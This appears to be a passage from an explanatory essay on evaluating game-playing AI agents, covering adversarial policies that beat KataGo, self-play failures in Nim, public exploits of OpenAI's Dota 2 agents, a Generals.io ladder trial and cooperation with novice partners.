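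The real games had the expected shape, but some games invented to study game theory did not. In Blotto, where two players divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as the players got stronger. Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, seemed to have a similar shape. It is much simpler than the poker people play, but its shape is a reason not to assume that every game with bluffing narrows at the top.

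The researchers also used these results to simulate training. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations ended up cycling through the same strategies. Larger ones reached a higher level before getting stuck, and above a critical size nearly all of them reached the best strategies. The simulation involved no learning, since it only selected from existing agents. It supports the claim about population size but doesn't show how large a population a real training run would need.

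The shape also depends on which strategies the researchers sampled. The StarCraft results came from 900 agents that DeepMind produced while training AlphaStar. Each new agent learned to beat earlier ones, so the earliest agents lost to nearly everything and looked as if they were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues say a fairer sample of weak strategies would probably have given a cone with a wide base.

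This matters when using the picture to choose weak opponents. Human beginners are not trying to lose, so they don't belong at the narrow bottom. They may belong in the wide part, and then the middle that a training population must cover would include beginners as well as club players. The human chess records that Sanjaya and colleagues studied suggest that the wide part is at club level instead, but those records also included more club players, which gave more chances to find cycles among them.

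Bertrand and colleagues later claimed that real games are transitive, which partly challenges the theory, even though Czarnecki and Gidel worked on both papers. If they are right, cycles between actual players must be rarer or weaker than the theory implies, and a fairly small training population might be enough.

### Reaching the top and handling everyone below it

Epstein recommends varied opponents so that the finished program can cope with weak players. Czarnecki and colleagues recommend them because, in their spinning-top theory, the agent must pass through a stage of middling strategies, and they note that the population of opponents can shrink as the agent improves. An agent that begins by imitating skilled people starts at a higher level and may skip the middle levels, where strategies vary most. This is efficient if the goal is to beat champions, but the agent may then get very little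 practice against the people who will later play it.

Skipping the middle of the skill range would do no harm in a game with perfect layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Real games are not layered this perfectly. Czarnecki and colleagues prove only that a higher cluster as a whole does at least as well as a lower one, so a strategy in the lower cluster may still beat one in the higher cluster.

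Suppose strategies A, B and C form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, and a clumsy strategy D beats A but loses to B and C. A player who chooses at random among A, B and C beats D two times in three, so Nash clustering puts those three in the first cluster and D in the second. But an agent that always plays A loses to D every time. Its developers could discover this by testing it against D, or against people who play like D, but not by testing it only against B and C. In cooperative games, researchers have a similar reason to train agents with weaker partners, often saved copies of the partly trained agent.

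## The case for testing against players who search for weaknesses

Some researchers think a test should establish whether anyone, of any rating, can find a line of play that the agent can't handle. They consider skill the wrong thing to vary when choosing test players. A club player who knows such a line may beat a superhuman program repeatedly, although she would lose to it in any normal game. A good test would therefore give someone the time and tools to look for such a line.

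Most of the evidence comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Go programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

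### How a poor player beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. When a self-play program looks ahead, it predicts its opponent's moves with its own network. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires a running copy of KataGo but no access to the numbers inside its network.

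The adversary started with a random network, so it would have lost almost every game to the full KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore had it play first against an early checkpoint from KataGo's training. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to a later checkpoint or let KataGo search more.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules that Go programs use. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that people don't normally score Go this way, and that KataGo would have won under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

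Another adversary, trained against the patched version of KataGo, won by capturing stones. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring.

This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 96% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even at 10 million visits a move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, an unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

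The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top theory suggests that such cycles should be rare among very strong players, but KataGo is in one despite its strength.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

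Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Testing only against champions would probably have missed the ring, and so would Epstein's approach of using a panel with players from every rating band.

### Why self-play left the gap

Self-play corrects a mistake only if the opposing copy of the network exploits it. If KataGo's network rates a ring of its stones as safe when it is in danger, the opposing copy makes the same error and misses the chance to capture it. Such positions rarely arise in self-play, particularly since the moves leading to them look poor by normal standards, so the network gets few examples that would correct its evaluation.

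Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and teach the agent to resist them, so the remaining ones are hard to find. Idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium strategy, which nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently had not converged to one.

Lan and colleagues found mistakes much closer to ordinary play. They took positions from Go games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself and added one black and one white stone where neither should matter. In 58% of the games, they found a position where the added stones made KataGo, simulating 50 continuations, choose a losing move. Amateurs who checked a sample agreed that KataGo's move was obviously inferior in 90% of cases.

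Beginners often waste moves, so one of the two extra stones is realistic. The other requires KataGo itself to waste a move, which, as Wang and colleagues object, an opponent can't force. The 58% therefore doesn't estimate how often KataGo would blunder against a beginner, but it does suggest that KataGo can misjudge positions only slightly different from those in its training games.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

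In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had been using the simplest since December 2022, starting a small share of its self-play games from positions containing the ring. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

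Tseng and colleagues found that later KataGo networks were still vulnerable to new versions of the trick. They also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An adversary using this "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

For another defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the earlier adversaries but lost most games to the newest one at 4,096 visits. The training also seems to have made it worse at normal Go, since it lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from.

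The remaining defence was a new kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network relies on local features to evaluate a group's safety and gets large rings wrong. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top humans but was still vulnerable to the same attack, although the adversary that beat it most often took several times as much computing power to train.

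The table shows how often an adversary trained against each program beat it, at two levels of search.

| Program attacked | 4,096 visits a move | 65,536 visits a move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because playing against an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They haven't ruled out a more general problem with deep learning.

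Losing to a clever opponent isn't always a serious fault, so they also propose a standard called human-robustness. They imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the agent's decisions to a person of ordinary competence. The agent is human-robust if there is no point at which this person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better.

None of the programs Tseng and colleagues tested meets this standard. They report that an amateur can make the right defensive move virtually 100% of the time, because she only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. The observer chooses when to take over, so she doesn't have to see the trap coming many moves in advance. This seems a sensible standard for an agent meant for the public. An agent can meet it and still lose to brilliant play, but not if it makes a blunder that most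 of its opponents would have avoided.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their arms race, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence did. They also cite another group's network, part convolutional and part transformer, that handled the ring positions better but not reliably. The latest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how newer ones would fare.

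### Nim, where more practice may not help

KataGo learned to handle particular rings after practising with them, but self-play has a more basic problem in Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The computer scientist Søren Riis calls Nim "a children's game with a complete mathematical solution" in a statement from Queen Mary University of London, *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*.

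The solution is to write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move is losing. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The left and right columns each contain two ones, but the middle column contains only one, so the player to move can win by reducing the heap of 3 to 1 (001), which makes every column even.

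In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026) explain why Nim is hard for a neural network. If you cover a corner of a Go board, you can still get some idea of who is ahead from the rest. If you cover one heap in Nim, you may learn nothing from the others, because the hidden heap can change an odd count to an even one. A network that has learned part of the rule may therefore do no better than one that has learned none of it.

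Self-play makes this harder because it labels positions by who went on to win. Early in training, both sides blunder and many labels are wrong. In most games a network can still learn a rough pattern from such data, but even a modest rate of wrong labels can prevent it from learning to tell whether a count is odd or even.

Zhou and Riis trained agents in the style of AlphaZero to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps, and compared their outputs with the exact solution. With five heaps, the network identified the winning side in about 90% of positions. With six, it was right a little over 60% of the time, and with seven, about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The seven-heap agent's preferred moves were hardly better than random, yet its Elo rating kept rising for about 420 rounds of training. The rating was based on games against its own earlier versions, none of which played Nim well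 either.

They use these results to distinguish two kinds of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An expert finds the best move in any position that legal play can produce.

Suppose a game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The player who moves first wins by removing the heap of two, after which the players take the remaining counters in turn. An agent can memorize this move and look perfect. But if a beginner moves first and takes a counter from one of the small heaps, the agent faces one heap of two and 99 heaps of one, and its memorized move would lose. It must instead take just one counter from the heap of two. To choose correctly in general, it has to tell whether the number of single-counter heaps is odd or even.

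The experiments used small networks and only 50 to 100 simulated continuations per move, so a larger system might do better. But *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found similar evidence in two other games, Connect Four and Chomp, where programs can calculate the correct moves exactly. The AlphaZero agents became strong in self-play but did not routinely play correctly. Adding an extra training signal helped substantially, especially in Chomp, which suggests the usual self-play signal is part of the problem.

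Nim also shows that a player can exploit an agent while knowing very little. Anyone, whatever their skill at other games, can learn the binary rule in an afternoon and use it against the seven-heap agent.

### Measuring exploitability in practice

Calculating an agent's exploitability exactly requires finding the best response to it, which is impossible in a game as large as Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) propose training an approximate best response instead. They freeze the agent, use search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it, and report how much the opponent wins. In small games, where they could calculate exploitability exactly, their method converged to the right answer. Wang and colleagues report that it also produced an opponent that beat a version of AlphaZero in 90% of Go games when AlphaZero played without search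 and 65% when it used 800 visits.

If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, and the players are equally likely to get each colour, the value of the game is 0.5. If an adversary wins 72% of its games against an agent, the agent's exploitability is therefore at least 0.22. It may be much higher, because a better adversary might win every game.

A failed search for weaknesses can be misleading. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against the final KataGo from their arms race won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, which made KataGo look safe. But the adversary from the arms race itself won 59% at the same setting. Anyone who reports that a search found no weakness should say how much computing power the search used, and preferably try several starting points.

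Some other tests take fewer resources. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) base a robustness score for StarCraft II agents on an agent's lowest win rate against any of seven fixed programs. This can reveal a bad matchup that an average would hide, but the programs can't search for new weaknesses. They consider a wide panel of human players perhaps the most informative test, but also the hardest to run.

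*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations an agent handles badly. It is fast because it doesn't train an opponent, but a situation it finds is an exploit only if an opponent can bring it about. Lan and colleagues' extra stones had the same problem.

### How often ordinary players meet the worst case

One objection to testing for the worst case is that it may almost never happen. KataGo was publicly available for about three years before a program trained to find its weaknesses discovered the ring exploit. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its normal games but only 10% when its opponent uses an exploit. If one game in 1,000 involves the exploit, the agent still wins 98.9% overall. A developer might reasonably work on problems that affect more players.

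This reply depends on the exploit staying rare. If one game in five involves it, the agent's overall win rate falls to about 81%. Finding the ring took thousands of days of computing time on a graphics processor, but a person who could read the game records could then copy it. Online players later found other versions themselves. Keeping an agent's network private is only a partial defence, since Pelrine's trick also worked on programs the adversary had never trained against. Some exploits are also easy to find from the start, as visitors showed with OpenAI's Dota 2 agent.

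Testing an agent against players who search for weaknesses matters more if many people will play it and discuss it than if a few will play it privately. It is especially valuable when players can win money or status by beating the agent.

Even an agent that nobody can exploit may be a poor choice for the public. It may fail to profit from a beginner's mistakes, or beat her so quickly that she stops playing. Searching for ways to beat the agent would reveal neither problem.

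This test has to change for cooperative games, because a partner who wants a low score can simply refuse to play properly. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this problem in a game where players collect coins. An ordinary adversary learned to collect none, so every agent, good or bad, scored zero against it. The paper proposes an adversary that has to play rationally rather than sabotage the game. This adversary revealed that one agent expected the two players always to move around each other clockwise. When its partner didn't, each waited for the other to get out of the way.

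## Whether strength against champions carries over to ordinary players in competitive games

OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent looks like the clearest evidence that success against champions doesn't carry over to ordinary players, since it lost to visitors at a tournament within days of beating some of the best players in the world. But OpenAI's account gives less information about how good those visitors were than one might expect.

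### Six professionals and a thousand games with visitors

The agent played a one-on-one version of Dota 2, in which each player controls a single character and wins by killing the opponent's character twice or destroying a tower. During development in 2017, the agent overtook OpenAI's testers in order, from lowest-rated to highest. It beat a tester rated 1,500 in early June and was winning most of its games against one rated 3,000 by the end of the month. On 8 July it barely got its first win against a semi-professional rated 7,500. We would expect this order if skill could be measured on a single scale, although OpenAI mentions only one tester at each level.

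Between 7 and 11 August, the agent played six current or former professionals and won 27 of 30 games. OpenAI kept improving it that week, so the players didn't all face the same version. Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, lost 6–0 to the newest version and called it unbeatable. He then won two of three games against the previous day's version.

The agent's only other loss that week was to Pajkatt, a professional rated 8,500. He bought an item called a magic wand unusually early, baited the agent into a fight and used the wand to heal himself. The agent was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played anyone with an early wand, because that wasn't among the few dozen combinations of items OpenAI had allowed in training. OpenAI then added Pajkatt's combination to the list and trained the agent further.

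OpenAI then set up the agent at The International, the tournament where it had appeared, and let visitors try to beat it by any means. Over more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit. One was to lead the computer-controlled soldiers around the map, as described at the start. Another was to start with two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made the player much faster than the agent. The player could use this speed to get an early kill, but then had to turn that lead into a second kill.

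The last exploit was to hit the agent with three to five "razes", a damaging spell, in quick succession at the start of the game. OpenAI says this took a lot of skill, and that several players rated 6,000 to 7,000 managed it. These players were far better than average, and some were rated about as highly as the former professional who had lost 3–0 to the agent that week.

OpenAI doesn't give the ratings of the people who used the other two exploits, or say how many games the visitors won. It describes only the razes as difficult, so the other two were presumably easier, and an average player could probably have learned to lead the soldiers around. That player would have beaten an agent that had beaten champions, but with a trick that no sensible opponent would fall for, and after being invited to look for one.

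Strange play didn't always work. The player SirActionSlacks failed to distract the agent by rushing it with couriers, the units that carry items to heroes.

### OpenAI Five's public trial

OpenAI's next agent, OpenAI Five, played the full five-against-five game. It beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Five days later, OpenAI opened it to the public in an event called Arena. OpenAI (2019) explained that it had known its one-on-one agent was exploitable and wanted to find out whether OpenAI Five was too.

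Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

The percentage is slightly inflated because Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins for the agent. People often gave up when they were losing, and sometimes quit right after choosing their heroes, before they had tested the agent at all. Abandoned games make up 3,140 of the agent's 7,215 wins. Without them, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

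The winning teams were also stronger than average. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, 115 players beat the agent in competitive games, and their average rating was 6,500. In 2017, at least 58% of Dota 2 players were rated below half that. A few of the winners may have been weak players, but there is no sign in the Arena results that weak players had an advantage over strong ones.

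Neither Berner and colleagues nor GamesBeat give the ratings of the teams that lost. Without them, we can't tell whether Arena showed that the agent handles ordinary players extremely well or was mostly a larger test against very strong ones. People who sign up to play a program that has just beaten the world champions are probably better than average, but the 3,193 teams can't all have been near-professionals.

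Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue the agent's weaknesses, and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. Brockman was not a neutral judge, but the agent's 42 losses in more than 7,000 games are consistent with his account. Players were sharing what they learned, so an easy exploit would have spread quickly and caused more losses.

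OpenAI Five's varied training may help explain why it held up so much better than its predecessor. It played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. Training also randomized which heroes appeared and which items they bought, so an unusual purchase like Pajkatt's would have been less unfamiliar. Berner and colleagues considered sufficiently diverse training games necessary for coping with human opponents. But OpenAI Five differed from the earlier agent in many other ways, including the game it played, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from this variety.

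Arena also used a restricted version of Dota 2. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the developers removed items that let a player control several units at once. These restrictions gave the public fewer unusual strategies to try.

### Two games for the champions, thousands for the public

It is tempting to compare OpenAI Five's perfect record against OG with its 42 losses to the public, and conclude that the public had found something that the champions had missed. But OG played only two games. Teams in Arena won about one game in 173. If OG had the same chance in each game, the probability that they would win at least one of their two games was

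1 − (172/173)² ≈ 1.2%.

Even if the agent were equally strong against both groups, we would expect it to lose no games to the champions and dozens to the public.

The two wins are also weak evidence of how often the agent would beat OG. If its chance of winning each game was 22%, it would still win both about 5% of the time. OG tried to exploit the agent's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, but two games leave very little time to find a weakness and practise using it.

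The same problem affects the one-on-one agent. It lost three of its 30 games against the professionals. At that rate, it would have lost about 100 of 1,000 games against the visitors, which is more than enough to produce three kinds of exploit and a reputation for being easy to fool. OpenAI would have to publish how many games the visitors won to show that they did better than the professionals.

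Retries give people more chances to win, and people also learn from them. GamesBeat reports that Arena players spent an average of two and a half hours playing with or against the agent, and that one person spent nearly 30 hours. The first human win came after 459 games. If people had been winning at the event's overall rate from the start, a wait that long would happen only about 7% of the time. They may have got better at beating the agent during the event, although one late first win is weak evidence of that.

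GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win had a win rate of 24%. If this figure pools all of their games, these 29 teams played about 175 games, or six each, while the other teams averaged just over two. Some of this difference is expected, since a team that plays more has more chances to win. But one team won ten times, and luck is unlikely to explain that when most teams never won. That team probably either was very good or had found a way of winning that it could repeat.

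A fair comparison between champions and ordinary players would use win rates and give both groups a similar amount of practice. The trial of a Generals.io agent comes closer to this than either of OpenAI's trials.

### A ladder with results for each rating band

In Generals.io, two players spread their armies across a grid, seeing only the squares near their own, and each tries to capture the other's base. Straka and colleagues' agent beat the two strongest human players. The researchers ran a single version of it on the game's public ladder for two months in 2026, where the site's matchmaking system chose its opponents. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, including 78 against other bots.

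The table shows its results against people, grouped by the rating the site displayed for the opponent at the time.

| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 110 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88.4% |

The agent won more often against weaker opponents, as Epstein's test requires. An agent that was good against champions but poor against everyone else would have shown the opposite pattern.

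These results are more striking because Straka and colleagues' agent learned only by playing its current self, starting from random play, without human games or a collection of older versions. Advocates of varied training would expect such an agent to have gaps in its play. An earlier Generals.io agent supports their concern. Its developers found that self-play with only wins and losses as rewards led to an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy. The new agent used the same rewards but became superhuman, which Straka and colleagues attribute to having enough computing power.

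The researchers did take one step that may have made the agent more robust. They averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training instead of using the final network. They suggest that this preserves responses to opponents the agent had stopped meeting in self-play. Once training was well under way, the averaged network was stronger in games against the latest one, by 65 Elo points on average. They didn't test whether it was also better against unusual human play.

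The lowest band can include strong players because the displayed rating is a cautious estimate, equal to the system's best guess of a player's skill minus three times its uncertainty. A strong player with a new account therefore starts with a low rating, and the site also began a new season in the middle of the trial. The agent's 88.4% win rate against this band may seem poor for a superhuman agent, and it would be a reason for concern if many of the 40 losses were to weak players.

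This affects the table quite a lot. The two best humans played 291 games against the agent during the two months, but the top band contains only 158 games, so at least 133 of theirs were in the lower bands, where they count as games against weaker players. These two players accounted for 82 of the agent's 192 losses to people, and the agent won 86% of its games against everyone else. Its true win rate against weak players is probably higher than the bottom row shows. One regular opponent, whose rating never rose above 53 in these games, lost all 14 games against the agent.

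The trial also tested better than OpenAI's did whether a player could find a weakness through repeated attempts. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, played the agent 256 times, including a few games after the two months ended. Every game was publicly recorded, so he could study how the agent played. He won 67 games (26%), but only two of his last seven, so he doesn't appear to have found a reliable exploit.

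However, the agent played few people for a test against the general public. Straka and colleagues counted 14,616 players on the ladder during the trial, and their agent played 173 accounts. Four people played 43% of its games against humans. The table also puts everyone rated below 80 in the bottom band, from decent amateurs to complete beginners, so it doesn't show how the agent does against beginners alone.

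Matchmaking on a ladder usually pairs players of similar strength, so the better an agent is, the fewer ordinary people it meets there. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2019 that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II after playing anonymously on the public ladder. This shows that it could handle strong players who were playing normally, but is much weaker evidence of how it would do against beginners. AlphaStar's training also included agents trained to beat particular groups of other agents, as Berner and colleagues describe, so it had more practice with awkward opponents than ordinary self-play provides.

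Anonymity also matters, because people who don't know that their opponent is a program have little reason to look for flaws that only a program would have. In Arena, everyone knew they were playing a program. The Generals.io trial was somewhere in between, because Straka and colleagues ran one account named "Average Joe" and another named "L_7d_gae90_30k_ema", which few people would mistake for a human player.

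### StarCraft bots and the people who judged them

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, compared skill groups directly in the original StarCraft, released in 1998, although with much weaker agents. They took 18 of the best bots from an annual competition held between 2011 and 2015, and recruited 15 novices, 15 medium players and 15 experts. Each person played one match against each of six bots, for 270 matches in all.

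The humans won 237 of the 270 matches, or 88%. Each group played 90 matches, of which the novices lost 25, the medium players 7 and the experts 1. The bots therefore did best against the least skilled group, as the Generals.io agent did. Most of the novices had played between 100 and 300 games online, so even they were not beginners.

Because experts beat the bots 99% of the time, the study can't show whether an agent that beats champions also beats novices. It does show that weaker players had no special advantage against these bots. Novices won less often than experts, so if their odd moves confused the bots, the confusion wasn't enough to make up for their lack of skill.

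Kim and colleagues were more interested in what people thought of the bots. After every match, the player scored the bot from 1 to 5 on each of seven criteria, such as decision making, resemblance to a human and overall performance. The researchers also ran a tournament of 9,450 games among 15 of the bots, leaving out three from 2011 that no longer worked with the tournament software. They then compared the tournament ranking with people's scores for overall performance.

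The correlation between the bots' tournament ranking and their ranking by people was 0.018, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. People rated the Skynet bots from 2011 to 2013 very highly, but those that entered the tournament did badly. Overkill, a 2015 bot, did well in the tournament, but people ranked it near the bottom. With only 15 bots, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 could easily give a result this close to zero, but a strong link between the two rankings is unlikely.

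This correlation reflects how good the bots seemed, not how often they won. A player may beat a bot easily and still admire its opening, or lose to a simple early attack and think the bot played stupidly. The experts lost almost no matches but gave the bots slightly higher scores than the medium players did. Kim and colleagues suggest that the experts were judging the bots' potential rather than the result of a single match.

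The study provides much less evidence on whether winning against bots carries over to winning against people. Each bot played only 15 people and won about two matches on average, which is too few to rank 18 bots. The limited evidence suggests some carry-over. The six bots from 2015 did well in the tournament, taking the first five places. They also accounted for 45% of the human losses, which works out to 15 wins in 90 matches, or 17%. The older bots won 18 of 180, or 10%, though the gap could be due to chance.

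Kim and colleagues conclude that competitions between bots are a poor measure of progress in playing against humans. Their data support this if progress means making bots that people think play well, but they had too few matches to tell whether it also holds for making bots that are harder for people to beat.

### Volunteers who beat a trained team

A small study from the games company Electronic Arts, *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), might seem to support the opposite view. Fifteen volunteers played a two-against-two shooting game in which a team wins by occupying a zone for a total of eight seconds. The volunteers' teams played 90 rounds against each of three kinds of opponent. One of these, a team trained by reinforcement learning, won one of its 90 rounds.

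The trained team that lost to the volunteers was weak and had not beaten any champions beforehand. In 1,000 rounds against a team following hand-written rules, it won 17% and lost 72%. It did almost as badly against a third team, in which a language model chose which of four learned skills each player should use. The volunteers' success therefore doesn't show how a strong agent would do against them.

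The agent's training may help to explain its weakness. Hösch and colleagues trained it half in self-play and half against a simple scripted team, which they used to avoid the gaps that self-play can leave. The scripted team went to the zone and shot at any enemy it could see, but it didn't coordinate or retreat when hurt.

The agent became good at shooting. In games between the three computer teams, it had the best ratio, at about two kills per death. But volunteers noticed that it tended to stay at a distance and shoot instead of fighting for the zone. This may work well against a scripted team that keeps walking to the same place, but it was nearly useless against people, who could take the zone and hold it. Adding a second kind of training opponent did not prepare the agent for human play, because that opponent played so simply.

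The other two teams provide better evidence about carry-over. When they played each other, the team with hand-written rules won slightly more often, by 51.5% to 46.4%, but the difference is small enough that it could be chance. Against the volunteers, the team directed by the language model won 23 of 90 rounds, and the team with hand-written rules won 12 of 90. Two agents that look equal when they play each other may therefore perform differently against people. But the same 15 people played all 180 rounds, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the rounds were independent.

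### Low skill and unfamiliar play

An opponent may be hard for an agent to deal with because she is unskilled or because she plays in a way the agent has never seen, and most of these cases mix the two reasons. Pajkatt's early magic wand was unfamiliar to the one-on-one Dota 2 agent, but he was one of the best players it faced. The trick that beat KataGo also depended on unfamiliarity rather than low skill.

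A small experiment with Toribash, a fighting game in which players control the joints of a humanoid body, shows that skill and unfamiliar play can jointly affect results. Kanervisto and Hautamäki (2019), in *ToriLLE*, trained agents mostly by self-play and tested two of them against two people, who each played five games. The person with more than 2,000 hours of experience in the game won all five, while the person with several hundred hours won two.

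In training, the agents had never met an opponent who threw them, and they did not resist when people threw them off the stage. Anyone who could throw them this way had an advantage, but the more experienced player still did better. Five games each is far too few to measure the difference, but the result is consistent with Arena, where the people who beat OpenAI Five were mostly very good at Dota 2.

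None of these studies documents an average player beating a champion-level agent by playing normally. The 40 losses in the lowest Generals.io band may include a few such games, but the agent lost less often there than in any other band. The StarCraft novices and the Electronic Arts volunteers won most of their games, but good players would also have beaten those agents. The visitors who led soldiers around the Dota 2 map come closest, but they were looking for a trick.

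Ordinary players can still threaten an agent, since a beginner may stumble into a position that the agent handles badly. But to win from there, she must also take advantage of the agent's mistake before making too many of her own. Her chance of doing so depends on how much skill the rest of the game requires.

The three exploits of the one-on-one agent required very different amounts of skill. The razes needed precise timing from the start, so a beginner would almost never win with them by accident. The faster hero gave a player an early kill, but the player still had to outplay the agent to get another. Leading the soldiers around the map required patience more than skill. This last kind of weakness is the most dangerous for an agent that will play the public, because someone who stumbles on it can win without being good at the game.

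## What happens when a player's mistakes also cost the agent

A beginner can lower a strong program's score more easily as its teammate than as its opponent. Teammates share a score, so the beginner's mistakes count against the program too, whereas an opponent would have to outplay it.

The reasoning that protects an equilibrium player in a two-player zero-sum game leads to the opposite result here. Let u(x, y) now be the score that the agent and its partner share, and let x\* and y\* again form an equilibrium. Then for any other strategy y that the partner might choose,

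u(x\*, y) ≤ u(x\*, y\*).

Here, when a partner departs from y\*, the score stays the same or falls, whereas in the zero-sum proof an opponent's departure left it the same or raised it. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't limit how far the score can fall.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a branch where a sensible opponent would hold it to 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a branch where a sensible partner would earn them both 8, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the lowest score in the game.

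### A cook who waits for onions

Two cooks are making onion soup, with a long counter between the onions and the pot. The cook near the onions can pass them over the counter or carry them around it. The cook near the pot can wait for onions to arrive or walk around to fetch them. The table shows how many soups they make in a few minutes.

| | Partner passes onions | Partner carries onions |
|---|---|---|
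| Agent waits at the pot | 6 | 2 |
| Agent fetches onions | 2 | 4 |

Waiting and passing is an equilibrium, and so is fetching and carrying. If an agent trains with copies of itself, they will probably settle on waiting and passing because it scores higher. From then on the onions always arrive, so the agent has little chance to learn what to do when they don't.

Now a novice takes over from the copy. She doesn't think to use the counter, so she carries every onion herself. The agent stands at the pot, and the team makes two soups instead of six. The novice is partly responsible, since she missed the fastest method. But an agent that fetched its own onions would have made four soups with the same novice.

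If the partner passes onions with probability p, waiting produces 6p + 2(1 − p) soups on average, and fetching produces 2p + 4(1 − p). Waiting is better only if p is more than a third. An agent that has played only with copies of itself behaves as if p were 1.

Training with both kinds of partner helps most if the agent can tell them apart. Suppose half its partners pass and half carry. An agent that always waits averages four soups, and one that always fetches averages three. An agent that watches the counter for a few seconds before deciding can average nearly five. Researchers therefore want agents to train with varied partners and also to adapt to the one they have. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate well with a partner the agent never trained with.

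### Self-play agents in a kitchen with people

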